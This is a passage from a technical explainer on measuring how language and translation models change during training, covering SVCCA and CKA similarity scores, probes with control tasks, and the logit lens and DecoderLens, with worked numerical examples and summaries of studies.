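CKA = 101 / (√2 × √10,001) ≈ 0.71

The lower score reflects a real change in the arrangement. In checkpoint A the first token is equally far from the second and the third, while in checkpoint B it is ten times farther from the third than from the second. But CKA measures the size of the change poorly, since a hundredfold stretch also gives about 0.71.

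Researchers disagree about whether a measure should ignore such a stretch. Raghu and colleagues ignore it because the next layer multiplies the representation by a weight matrix, so it can undo any invertible linear transformation and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale affects training, since gradient descent learns faster along high-variance directions. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to share their highest-variance directions, which suggests that variance carries information. CCA is therefore better for testing whether information is still linearly available, and CKA for testing whether the tokens keep their arrangement.

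The example can be extended to show what each measure ignores.

| Change from checkpoint A to checkpoint B | Mean canonical correlation | SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes rotate together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both axes stretch tenfold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One axis stretches tenfold | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| A dominant axis stays the same, and an unrelated axis replaces one a tenth as long | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9999 |

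In the last row, the dominant axis accounts for 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so the 99% cut removes the small axis from both checkpoints. CKA has no cut, but it weights each direction by its variance, so the small axis barely affects the score. If the small axis had separated singular nouns from plural ones, the model could have lost that distinction while both scores stayed near 1.

This result depends on how the 99% threshold is calculated. The main text of Raghu and colleagues' paper refers to 99% of the variance, which is proportional to the squares of the singular values, but the appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. Under the appendix's rule, the dominant axis accounts for only 10/11 of the total, so SVCCA keeps both axes and gives 0.5. Researchers who report a 99% threshold should state which rule they used.

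### The order in which layers settle

Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to trace how layers approach their final form. They trained two kinds of image classifier and compared each layer, at many points in training, with every layer of the finished network. The layers nearest the input reached their final form first, though the very top layers did not fit this pattern. In a recurrent language model, which processes text one word at a time and updates a running state, lower layers also reached their final form before higher ones.

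They then stopped training the lower layers of the image networks early, one after another. Averaged over ten runs, this saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images. This is better evidence than the similarity curves that the lower layers had little of importance left to learn, because freezing them should otherwise have reduced accuracy.

The curves alone are easy to overinterpret. Similarity to the final checkpoint always reaches 1 at the end of training, and it would rise even in a layer whose weights drifted randomly. A falling learning rate adds to the impression of convergence by slowing change in every layer near the end. Differences between layers of the same network are more informative than the rise itself, and a comparison with step 0 shows how much of the similarity existed before training.

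Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found the opposite order, with the first layer settling slightly later than the second. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with no separate encoder, for 50 epochs on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. They then compared the checkpoint from the end of each epoch with the finished model.

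Saphra and Lopez suggest that their much larger training set explains the discrepancy, because it gave the model enough data in the early epochs. The number of updates supports this explanation. Each batch held 40 sequences of 35 tokens, so the first epoch took about 162,000 updates, and any bottom-up order could have appeared and disappeared before the first checkpoint. Because the model had two layers and the difference was small, their result is weak evidence against the general pattern, but it does show that the pattern doesn't always hold.

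Neither study covers encoder-decoder models. In a Transformer of this kind, the meaning of "bottom" is unclear because the lowest decoder layer already receives the output of the highest encoder layer through cross-attention. A study of such a model would have to trace the encoder and the decoder separately.

### What a language model learns first

In their main experiment, Saphra and Lopez instead used SVCCA to compare each checkpoint of the language model with separate networks they had trained to predict linguistic tags. Each tagger was a one-layer LSTM that predicted the next word's tag, just as the language model predicted the next word. They reasoned that if the language model's representation encodes the next word's part of speech, it should resemble the representation of a network trained only to predict parts of speech.

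The study used five sets of tags. Two were for parts of speech, with 17 and 36 classes, and two for word-level meaning, with 14 and 67. The fifth was for topic, and tagged each word with the Wikipedia article it came from, out of 100 long articles. In the sentence "These cats live in that house", the coarse part-of-speech tags for the first three words are determiner, noun and verb. If the sentence comes from an article about pets, every word has the topic tag "pets".

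An SVCCA score of 0.3 or 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, so Saphra and Lopez first established what high and low scores look like. They trained a second language model on the same data from a different initialisation and used its final state as a reference. The first model's similarity to this reference rose during training but levelled off near 0.64, so they didn't expect any tagger to score higher. For a lower bound, they trained taggers on randomly shuffled tags. These taggers still scored above zero, probably because the structure of English shapes a network's representations even when its targets are meaningless.

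In the LSTM layers, the language model most resembled the tagger for coarse parts of speech. It resembled the semantic taggers less and the topic tagger least, and its similarity to the topic tagger was the slowest to stabilise. That similarity rose over the course of training but was lower than the model's similarity to the topic tagger's shuffled counterpart. Saphra and Lopez interpret this to mean that the model first discards the wider context that would identify a topic and later learns to retain more of it. In their account, part of speech is the natural way to make good predictions early on, and longer-range information becomes useful later.

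By contrast, the word embeddings, which represent each word without its context, were most similar to the taggers' embeddings at the start and then became less similar. The first LSTM layer's similarity to the taggers also fell, but later recovered. Saphra and Lopez suggest that networks trained on different language tasks first learn the same easy properties of words and then specialise.

The contrast between coarse part of speech and topic is fairly solid, since both taggers used the same Wikipedia text. The rank of the semantic tags is less certain because those taggers were trained on a different corpus, although a test on that corpus produced curves of similar shape. The ranking also depends on the taggers' task. When they labelled the current word instead of predicting the next word's tag, coarse part of speech no longer consistently ranked first.

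Saphra and Lopez concluded that probes, the small classifiers that other researchers train to read a property from a representation, are ineffective for studying learning dynamics. Their own probes' accuracy stayed fairly flat throughout training, while the language model's loss and SVCCA scores changed considerably. Their conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because we would also expect flat accuracy if probes could already read the property after the first 162,000 updates.

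Their argument about computing time is more convincing. The SVCCA experiments took hours, while the probes took days. Each tagger needs training only once, but probing needs a new probe for each layer at every epoch. Studying five properties in three layers over 50 epochs would require 750 probes but only five taggers.

### Encoder-decoder translation models

No comparable study seems to follow a translation model through dense checkpoints. The closest evidence comes from *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019), which applied SVCCA to a 375-million-parameter encoder-decoder Transformer. Google had trained the model on more than 25 billion sentence pairs to translate between English and 102 other languages. Most of the paper examines the finished model, but one experiment compares the model before and after further training.

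Kudugunta and colleagues used about 3,000 test sentences, each available in every language. The tokens of a sentence and its translation don't line up, since the two usually differ in length, so the researchers averaged the token representations in each sentence and compared the averages. Comparing two checkpoints of one model doesn't have this problem, because the same token can provide a row in both matrices.

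The encoder's representations grouped languages by family. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even though the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman script. When the model translated into English, the representations of the source languages became more similar from the bottom of the encoder to the top. When it translated from English, the representations of the same English sentences instead diverged according to the target language. A change in the encoder during training may therefore reflect the translation the model has to produce rather than something it has learned about the source.

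They fine-tuned the model separately on 12 language pairs for 40,000 steps each and compared the top encoder layer before and after for every language. The languages whose representations changed most also lost the most translation quality. Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, for which the model had plenty of data, changed little whatever the fine-tuning language. Languages related to the fine-tuning language were also fairly stable. For example, fine-tuning on Turkish had little effect on other Turkic languages. Nyanja was an exception, because fine-tuning on it damaged all the language pairs about equally. The embeddings barely changed in any of these runs, with correlations above 0.98.

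This is good evidence that SVCCA similarity can fall when an encoder-decoder model loses an ability. It doesn't establish that SVCCA would track how a model first learns that ability, because fine-tuning disturbs a representation that already works.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on translation models and small image networks. They took ten networks that differed only in their initial weights and checked whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same position. On the image networks, linear CKA matched the right layer 99.3% of the time and SVCCA 9.9% of the time, no better than guessing. This result did much to damage SVCCA's reputation.

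However, the paper's appendix repeats the test on the encoders of English–German Transformers, using 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences, and every measure passed. SVCCA identified the correct sublayer out of 12 in 76% to 90% of cases, and linear CKA in 74% to 96%, depending on where in the sublayer the representation came from. CKA did reveal one pattern that CCA could not, caused by differences in scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers. The image result is therefore a poor reason to reject SVCCA for work on translation encoders.

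Comparisons between different architectures need more caution. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that networks trained on the same task grouped by architecture under both SVCCA and CKA. A low similarity score between an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model may therefore reflect their architectures as much as what each has learned.

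In *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, Stap (2025) compared the weighted sums of encoder vectors that cross-attention passes to the decoder. The more similar these sums were across languages, the more translation quality tended to gain from multilingual training. They would also be natural to compare between checkpoints of a translation model.

### Too few tokens for the number of dimensions

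CCA can always find a perfect fit if a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens. For example, a layer with 4,096 dimensions, tested on 4,000 tokens, would match random noise perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations gives the same score to every representation with at least as many dimensions as tokens, provided that the tokens' vectors are linearly independent.

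Adding tokens reduces the problem only gradually. For two unrelated sets of random vectors, the average squared canonical correlation is about p/n, where n is the number of tokens and p is the number of directions in the wider set. With 1,000 directions and 10,000 tokens, this is about 0.1, so noise alone produces correlations of around 0.3. With 100,000 tokens, the correlations fall to around 0.1.

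Kudugunta and colleagues had about 3,000 sentences. If the 99% cut left 500 directions, for example, chance alone would produce correlations of around 0.4. Their comparisons between languages can still be valid if the chance level is similar for each language, but the absolute values are hard to interpret. In a study of checkpoints, the number of retained directions may change during training, which would change the chance level and could create a false trend.

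CKA still gives meaningful differences when a layer has more dimensions than there are tokens, but small samples inflate it too. For two unrelated sets of noise with n tokens and p equally strong dimensions, linear CKA is roughly p/(n + p), or 0.5 when n equals p. An unbiased estimator corrects for this, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists unbiased CKA among the measure's variants. For both CKA and SVCCA, the similarity due to chance can be estimated by shuffling the rows of one matrix, so that its tokens no longer match those of the other, and computing the score again.

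Storage need not limit the sample size. Linear CKA needs only the column averages and the products XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX, which can be added up batch by batch while both checkpoints run. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, each product takes up 67 MB at 4 bytes per number, regardless of the number of tokens. SVCCA can work from the same three matrices.

### A few dominant directions

The study of anisotropy by Holmström and colleagues found a pattern in real language models similar to the last row of the table above. Anisotropy means that representations occupy a narrow part of the available space. In the 21 decoder-only models they compared, the average cosine between two random token vectors was between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where languages mixed most, so almost any two token vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

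The variance was just as concentrated in many of them. In the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and the BLOOM models above 1 billion parameters, two directions out of 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions accounted for 98% of the variance at those layers. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language. The probes performed at chance in the main subspace, but were right 96% to 99% of the time in the directions that the cut had removed.

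One of the four measures in the study starts with this same cut, then models each language as a cluster and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. With the information about language removed, many tokens did, so the measure wrongly indicated strong mixing. It understated mixing in XGLM, a multilingual model family whose variance is spread over thousands of directions. The 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM scored 0.03, the same as the mainly English OPT-6.7B, although XGLM was much better at applying what it had learned in English to other languages.

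This casts some doubt on the abrupt change in this cluster measure reported for BLOOM-1b1. The change was probably not just an artefact, since a second measure, interlingual local overlap (ILO), jumped at the same time. ILO uses the full representation and measures how often a token's five nearest neighbours belong to other languages.

The two measures can still differ widely for the same change. After instruction tuning, the cluster measure for the smallest BLOOM model rose from 0.21 to 0.84, while ILO rose only from 0.25 to 0.37. The number of directions needed to explain 98% of the variance at the peak layer fell from 20 to 2. Someone using only the cluster measure would probably have overestimated how much the languages had merged.

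CKA also did badly. It stayed between 0.58 and 0.73 for all 21 models, and its rank correlation with how well they transferred abilities from English to other languages was only 0.14. ILO had a correlation of 0.90 and was the only measure whose relation to transfer held up within model families. Holmström and colleagues say that the shared direction of the vectors inflates CKA. This can't be the whole explanation, because CKA subtracts the average and so removes any shift common to all tokens. A more likely cause is the weight CKA gives to a few high-variance directions.

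Applying these results to checkpoint comparisons is an inference, because the study compared languages within a model, didn't test SVCCA and included no encoder-decoder models. But SVCCA also keeps only the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, so in a layer where two directions hold 98% of it, the score could be the average of just a few correlations. The good results on English–German encoders suggest that their variance was less concentrated in a few directions, but this may not be true of a new model.

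Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting two figures alongside any similarity score: the number of directions needed for 98% of the variance and the average cosine between random vectors. In a study of training, both are worth reporting at every checkpoint. If the number of directions drops sharply between two checkpoints, a jump in similarity at the same point may come more from how the measure behaves than from what the model has learned. Recomputing the score without the few directions with the most variance shows how much they contribute to it.

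Another remedy is to compare neighbourhoods instead of the overall arrangement. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting during further training, gives the formula for CKNNA, a local version of CKA. CKNNA includes a pair of tokens in the sums only if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours in both sets of representations. If every pair qualifies, the result is ordinary CKA. The restriction keeps distant pairs from dominating the score. However, the researcher has to choose k, and the score may not reflect a rearrangement of whole groups of tokens.

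### Similar representations with different functions

SVCCA and CKA describe a layer's output but don't account for how the rest of the network uses it. Variance along a direction that no later layer uses can grow during training and lower the CKA between checkpoints without changing any predictions. A direction with little variance can determine whether the model chooses "is" or "are", yet barely affect CKA. Researchers can also alter a network to make its CKA score very high or very low while its behaviour stays almost the same.

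Raghu and colleagues showed that the directions SVCCA finds can matter to a network's function. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 leading directions, the network classified images almost as accurately as before. But that network sorted images into only ten classes, whereas a language model predicts which of tens of thousands of tokens comes next and may depend on many more small distinctions.

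The best safeguard is to measure behaviour as well. Kudugunta and colleagues measured translation quality. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA on an image network that was too deep and found that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

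A more direct way to compare two checkpoints of a translation model is to pass the earlier encoder's output to the later decoder through a linear map fitted on separate text. If the loss on the reference translations barely rises, the earlier encoder's output already contained the information the later decoder uses, even if CKA between the two encoders is low. If the loss rises sharply despite high CKA, the encoder has changed in a way that affects the decoder but that CKA did not detect.

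## Reading what each layer holds with probes and with the decoder

A similarity score shows how much a layer has changed between two checkpoints, but not whether the layer now distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones. To find that out, a researcher can train a probe to predict from the layer's vectors whether the subject is singular or plural, or pass the vectors to the part of the model that produces words and read its output.

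### Training a new probe at every checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model starts to represent subject number. The test needs sentences labelled singular or plural, a layer, and a token position, such as the last word before the verb. The procedure at each checkpoint is:

1. Run the model on the sentences with its weights frozen, and record the vector h at the chosen layer and position.
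2. Train a new probe on some of the sentences. A linear probe computes Wh + b, which gives one score per class, and learns W and b from the labels.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining sentences.
4. Move to the next checkpoint and repeat, with the same sentences, the same split, and the same probe size and training schedule.

If the probe or its training set grew between checkpoints, accuracy could rise without any change in the model. The probe can also score well by memorising that "keys" is plural if the word occurs in both its training and test sets. He and colleagues prevented this in most of their probes by putting all prompts that shared a noun in the same set.

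The probe should also be simple. In a pilot study for *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that probes with a hidden layer scored far better than linear ones even on a model with random weights. A probe that does well before the model has learned anything can't show when the model learns, so they used linear probes.

### Comparing with an untrained model

Even a linear probe often beats chance at step 0. An untrained network gives "key" and "keys" different vectors, and the probe can learn from its own training examples which vectors belong to plural nouns. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) therefore calls information decodable if a probe can extract it, and emergent if the probe does better on the trained model than on a random model of the same architecture. This comparison was particularly necessary in that study because the researchers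 trained the token embeddings together with the classifier, which made it easier for the probe to learn the task itself.

*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) probed Wav2Vec2, a speech encoder, at successive checkpoints. Scores for most linguistic structures rose from the start of training, but most of them overtook a non-speech baseline only at around step 10,000. Without the baseline, the rising scores would have dated the start of linguistic learning too early.

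It also helps to compare probes with a classifier that uses only the words of the sentence, without any network. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, a decoder-only model, for a moral distinction that depends on how the words of a sentence combine. At the final checkpoint, probes trained on three types of sentence construction averaged 0.85 on a fourth. A classifier given only the words, without their order, scored 0.60.

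### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for memorisation. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Nothing in a model's training links its representations to these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

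If a probe gets 92% on the real tags and 80% on the random ones, its selectivity is 12 points. A probe that gets 80% on random tags can recognise most words and look up an arbitrary label for them, so it could have learned many of the real tags the same way. But the 12 points don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the model's grammar, because the probe could get the same word right either by looking up its label or by using the grammar.

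Hewitt and Liang's results show why the control is worth running, because two probes with nearly identical accuracy on real tags differed widely on random ones. On ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

The random-tag control is useless if none of the test words occur in the probe's training data, because the probe can only guess the random tag of a new word. But such a split already rules out memorising the test words, so it can replace the control.

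Selectivity is harder to interpret across checkpoints. Suppose that later in training the probe still gets 92% on the real tags but only 65% on the random ones. Selectivity has risen from 12 to 27 points, but only because accuracy on the random tags fell. The model may have made individual words harder to recognise without representing part of speech any more clearly.

Something like this happened in OLMo-2-7B. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that probes for a word's lemma (its dictionary form) became less accurate during training while their selectivity rose, so accuracy on the control must have fallen even faster. The paper attributes this to the model refining its representations and suppressing irrelevant correlations, but the results are equally consistent with word identity becoming harder to read with a linear probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy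 dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A trajectory should therefore show both accuracies and not just the difference.

Random tags also test for only one shortcut, memorising a tag for each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task always gives "love" the same tag, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best possible strategy for the control task, but it would fail on part of the real task.

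### Why an old probe fails on a new checkpoint

Although training one probe and applying it to every checkpoint would be less work, Barez and colleagues warn that a probe degrades when applied to checkpoints it wasn't trained on, because the model may encode the same information along different directions at different times.

For example, in two dimensions, singular subjects might lie at (1, 0) and plural ones at (−1, 0) at the first checkpoint. A probe trained there learns the weights (1, 0), so its score is the first coordinate, and it predicts "singular" if the score is positive. Further training rotates the vectors by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now gives every subject a score of zero and can't separate singular from plural, while a new probe with weights (0, 1) classifies every subject correctly. A shift can make the old probe fail too. If training instead adds 3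 to the first coordinate, the subjects move to (4, 0) and (2, 0), and the old probe labels all of them singular.

If an old probe fails but a newly trained one works, the information has moved; if both fail, it is gone, or at least a linear probe can no longer find it. *Represented but misread* (2026) made this comparison across post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Probes trained on the raw model to detect a text's authorship still worked on the post-trained model at the text's own tokens, but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. Newly trained probes also lost some accuracy at that position in four of six model families, on at least one corpus. Early pretraining probably changes a model's representations much more than post-training does, so old probes are likely to transfer less well between early checkpoints.

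### Where to attach a probe in an encoder-decoder model

A translation model has three natural places for a probe.

| Place | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder output (one vector per source token) | The encoder offers the property to the decoder | Whether the decoder uses it |
| Cross-attention output (one vector per target position) | Information about the property reaches the decoder at this step | Whether it affects the prediction |
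| Decoder state (one vector per target position) | The decoder has the property available as it predicts the next token | Whether it came from the source or from the target prefix |

Probing the decoder state is more useful when the target prefix doesn't already reveal the property being probed. In the "The man sleeps" example, suppose the decoder has the prefix "L'homme" and must produce the verb next. The prefix shows that the subject is singular, so a probe for subject number could succeed even if the decoder ignored the source. Tense is a better choice because "L'homme" can continue with "dort" (sleeps) or "dormait" (was sleeping). If the test set contains every sentence in both tenses, the prefix gives no clue about tense, so any information about it in the decoder's state must have come through cross-attention.

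The three accuracy curves could then show which part of a translation model delays its development. If tense becomes readable in the encoder output long before it does in the cross-attention output, the encoder represented tense before the decoder learned which source positions to attend to. Each of the three places needs its own step-0 baseline. "Sleeps" and "slept" are different tokens, so even an untrained encoder gives them different vectors, and an untrained cross-attention layer passes on a blend of those vectors.

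A low score in the cross-attention output at one step is weak evidence that the information is absent, because the decoder may have collected it at an earlier step or in another layer.

### Grammar before facts in RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues applied the checkpoint-by-checkpoint approach to RoBERTa, an encoder-only model that learns to fill in masked words. They trained a 125-million-parameter version for 1 million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints, many from the first 12,800 steps. Four of their five sets of tests used the model's own predictions, and the fifth used trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech. These probes took a weighted mix of all the layers as input, so they can show when the model learned a property but not which layer holds it.

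The trained probes made 97% of their improvement in the first 20% of training. On grammar tests that compare two sentences, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and the same sentence with "disgusts", the model took 36% of training to reach 97% of its best average score. On most tests of facts and common sense, it needed more than half of training. Many reasoning abilities never developed. The model did best with random weights on a test that asks whether something always or never happens. On a test of antonyms, its performance rose, fell and rose again.

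Part of this order may come from the scoring. Guessing gives 50% on the grammar pairs, but to get a fact right the model must rank the correct word above every other word in its vocabulary. Tests that start high also need less improvement to reach the 97% threshold. A score that climbs from 50% to 80% passes 97% of its maximum at 77.6%, after 92% of its improvement, whereas a score that starts at zero must make 97% of its improvement.

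These effects are probably too small to explain the whole gap between grammar and facts. The order also held when Liu and colleagues trained models on only encyclopaedia text, only news or only stories, and on corpora of different sizes. But the result for reasoning comes from a small model from 2021, so we can infer little from it about what current models learn.

### Are probes too insensitive to track learning?

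Saphra and Lopez judged probes ineffective for studying learning, but their first checkpoint may have come too late to show any improvement. Liu and colleagues had many earlier checkpoints, and their linear probes recorded a steep rise. The OLMo-2 1B study, which had a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, also showed the moral distinction emerging and then levelling off. The encoding was clearest in layers 8 to 10.

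The criticism is fair for later training. The OLMo-2 accuracy held steady after its early rise, and most of the speech probes reached their ceiling before step 100,000. Once a probe gets nearly everything right, accuracy can't show further improvement. Barez and colleagues describe an alternative based on minimum description length, which measures how complex a probe must be as well as how accurate it is. A property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it, so the score can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off.

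No gain in sensitivity will show whether the model uses what the probe finds. One test, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction from the representation. If w is the direction, the edited vector is

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so only the first coordinate changes. If the model then makes more mistakes on the relevant task, it probably relied on that direction, although the removal may also have damaged something else. If the error rate doesn't change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. In a study of training, w has to come from a probe trained at the same checkpoint, for the reasons given above.

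### When a fact reaches the output

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked factual knowledge and the components that recall it across 40 checkpoints of the decoder-only OLMo-7B. They gave the model prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of" and checked whether the first token of its answer was right. For 113 facts whose answers were mostly places, such as capitals and company headquarters, accuracy first reached 0.8 after 104 billion training tokens. For 47 facts whose answers were people's names, such as film directors, accuracy first reached that level after 293 billion.

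Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places. Their results offer some support, because from about 272 billion training tokens onward, the right name was usually among the model's ten most probable tokens even when it wasn't the first. The timings are approximate because each name accounts for 2 percentage points of accuracy and the checkpoints are about 21 billion training tokens apart.

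The study calls this method probing, but it used no trained classifier. The method shows when in training the model starts to give the right answer, and a probe might have found the same information in the model's layers earlier in training.

He and colleagues show how the two dates can separate. The output matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, has one row w for each of them. A token's score is h · w, where h is the last layer's vector, and both factors change during training:

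change in score = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw.

Suppose h and w each have one dimension, and h grows from 1 to 2 while w grows from 1 to 3, so the score rises from 1 to 6. Of those 5 points, 1 comes from the change in h alone, 2 from the change in w alone, and 2 from both changing together, but we can't work out this split from the score alone.

To separate the two contributions, He and colleagues kept the vector fixed and swapped the matrix. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B wrongly scored "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they multiplied the same vector by the matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher. In the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, probes could read subject number before the model's own matrix, or that of any intermediate checkpoint, produced the right verb. In their small training runs, a higher learning rate for the output matrix closed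 this gap sooner, which is causal evidence, though from single runs.

In the models that He and colleagues studied, the output matrix reorganised most within the first few percent of training. OLMo-7B reached 0.8 on places after 3.8% of its training and on names after 10.7%. A slow output matrix could have delayed the result for places, but it is unlikely to explain why names came so much later.

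### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, multiplies an intermediate layer's vector by the same output matrix to show which tokens would score highest if the model stopped at that layer. (Logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities.) The lens often gives sensible words because each Transformer layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing it, so the vector tends to approach its final form gradually.

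The lens can fail when an early layer holds information in a form that the output matrix can't decode. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map and an offset for each layer, trained so that its predictions match the model's final ones. But a map trained to imitate the final answer can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to see. The output matrix also changes during training, which is a problem for both lenses in a study of checkpoints.

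In an encoder-decoder model, the logit lens works only on the decoder. The encoder and decoder don't share a residual stream, so the output matrix has no direct connection to the encoder's vectors.

### DecoderLens on translation and speech

Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, solved this by using the whole decoder as the lens. Normally the decoder attends to the output of the encoder's last layer. DecoderLens stops the encoder at layer i, applies the usual final normalisation f, and lets the decoder attend to that instead:

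DecoderLens(x, i) = Decoder(f(Encoderᵢ(x))).

The result is a complete translation or transcript for each encoder layer, and the method needs no training.

They applied it to the finished 600-million-parameter version of NLLB, a multilingual translation model, with 1,012 test sentences per language. One English sentence said that a man named Siminoff appeared on the shopping channel QVC in late 2017. From the first of the 12 encoder layers, the decoder generated fluent French about television that was unrelated to the sentence. At layer 4, it generated a statement that the television channel had been put up for sale, a misreading of "shopping". At layer 5, the output correctly stated that Siminoff appeared on QVC in 2017. It included "shopping" at layer 7, and "in 2017" changed to "late 2017" at layer 11.

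On average, translation quality rose steeply about halfway through the encoder, but not for translation into Xhosa and Zulu, for which the model had less training data. The intermediate translations followed the source's word order more closely than human translations did.

Whisper, an encoder-decoder speech model, showed a similar progression in tests on 100 sentences in each of nine languages. In the 24-layer medium version, the first seven layers typically produced no text. The next few produced unrelated words, and layers 12 and 13 produced long repetitions. In one example, most of the correct transcript appeared at layer 15, but with "not news" instead of "not in use", an error that disappeared at layer 21. Information needed for transcription appeared in earlier layers than information needed for translation.

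It is easy to infer too much or too little about a layer from these outputs. Fluent text may come from the decoder alone. When Langedijk and colleagues gave random noise to the decoder of a small model trained on logic problems, it still wrote answers in the correct format. Empty or irrelevant text may only mean that the decoder can't use the way the layer represents information. The seven silent layers of Whisper could contain much information about the speech, and a probe would test that.

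Intermediate layers can do better than the last one. In Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder language model, intermediate layers gave the correct capital city more often than the last layer when the prompt was capitalised normally, but the last layer did best when the prompt was in lower case. Langedijk and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is the cause, since the tokeniser split 188 of 193 lower-case country names into several pieces but only 87 of the capitalised ones.

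### A proposal for crossing encoder and decoder checkpoints

DecoderLens was designed for a finished model with a fixed decoder. If a researcher applies it at every checkpoint, the decoder changes along with the encoder, and better output at layer 5 could be due to either. To separate the two, a researcher could use the following procedure, which is a proposal and not an established method: pair encoders and decoders from different checkpoints, give every pair the same reference prefixes, and record its loss on the reference translations.

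The table gives invented losses per token for one early and one late checkpoint. In the last row, the decoder receives the encoder's output for a different sentence.

| Input to the decoder | Early decoder | Late decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Early encoder | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Late encoder | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Wrong source sentence | 5.1 | 4.0 |

Most of the drop from 5.0 to 3.4 in the first row occurs because the late decoder is better at predicting French from the prefix, reaching 4.0 even with the wrong source. The right source improves on that by only 0.6 with the early encoder, against 2.0 with the late one. With the early decoder, the gains are 0.1 and 0.2. In this example, the early encoder therefore held some usable information that the early decoder did not use, but most of the final benefit required changes to both. Because a wrong sentence can mislead a good decoder, it would be sensible to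 repeat the baseline with an average encoder vector.

A small gain could also mean that the two parts no longer fit together. To check, the researcher can insert a fitted linear map between them, as described earlier for two checkpoints. Joining parts of two networks through a small trained layer is called model stitching. Like a probe, the map may learn part of the task itself, so it should have the same size and training text for every pair. The researcher should also fit a map for the step-0 encoder to see how much the map achieves without a trained encoder.

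The matrix swap by He and colleagues is a close precedent, although they used decoder-only models and exchanged a single matrix instead of a whole decoder. In their results, a probe found subject number in the early vectors, but none of the intermediate matrices could recover it, so a failed combination doesn't prove that the information is missing. A probe on the encoder output should accompany the crossed test.

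Ten checkpoints and 12 encoder layers give 10 × 10 × 12 = 1,200 combinations, each with its own linear map. Using five checkpoints and only the encoder's final output reduces this to 25, which is enough to show whether the encoder or the decoder was limiting the model. Intermediate layers can then be tested wherever the pattern changes.

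## Measuring when a translation model begins to use the source text

Giving the decoder the wrong source sentence shows how much the right one lowers the loss, but not which tokens a particular prediction depended on. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) gave each token in the source and the target prefix a share of each prediction. The source contribution is the sum of the source tokens' shares. They found that during the training of an encoder-decoder model, it first fell, then rose quickly, then changed very little.

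### Passing a prediction back to the input

The method adapts layerwise relevance propagation, a technique from image recognition. It starts with the score of the model's top-ranked token and distributes it backwards through the network. Each neuron passes on everything it receives to the neurons that fed it, so the total stays the same. At each decoder layer, some of the score crosses to the encoder through cross-attention and ends up at the source tokens. The rest ends up at the target prefix.

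Dividing by the total gives shares that add up to 1. Suppose a model has read "The man sleeps", has written "L'homme" and now predicts "dort". The shares might be 0.5 for "sleeps", 0.2 for "man", 0.1 for "The" and 0.2 for the prefix. The source contribution is then

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

For the first word of a translation it is always 1, because there is no prefix yet.

The result depends on how each neuron divides what it passes back. Suppose a neuron adds up three inputs of +3, +1 and −2 and has a relevance of 1 to distribute. The rule that Voita and colleagues adopted has two settings, α and β, which add up to 1:

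share of an input = α × (its part of the positive total) + β × (its part of the negative total)

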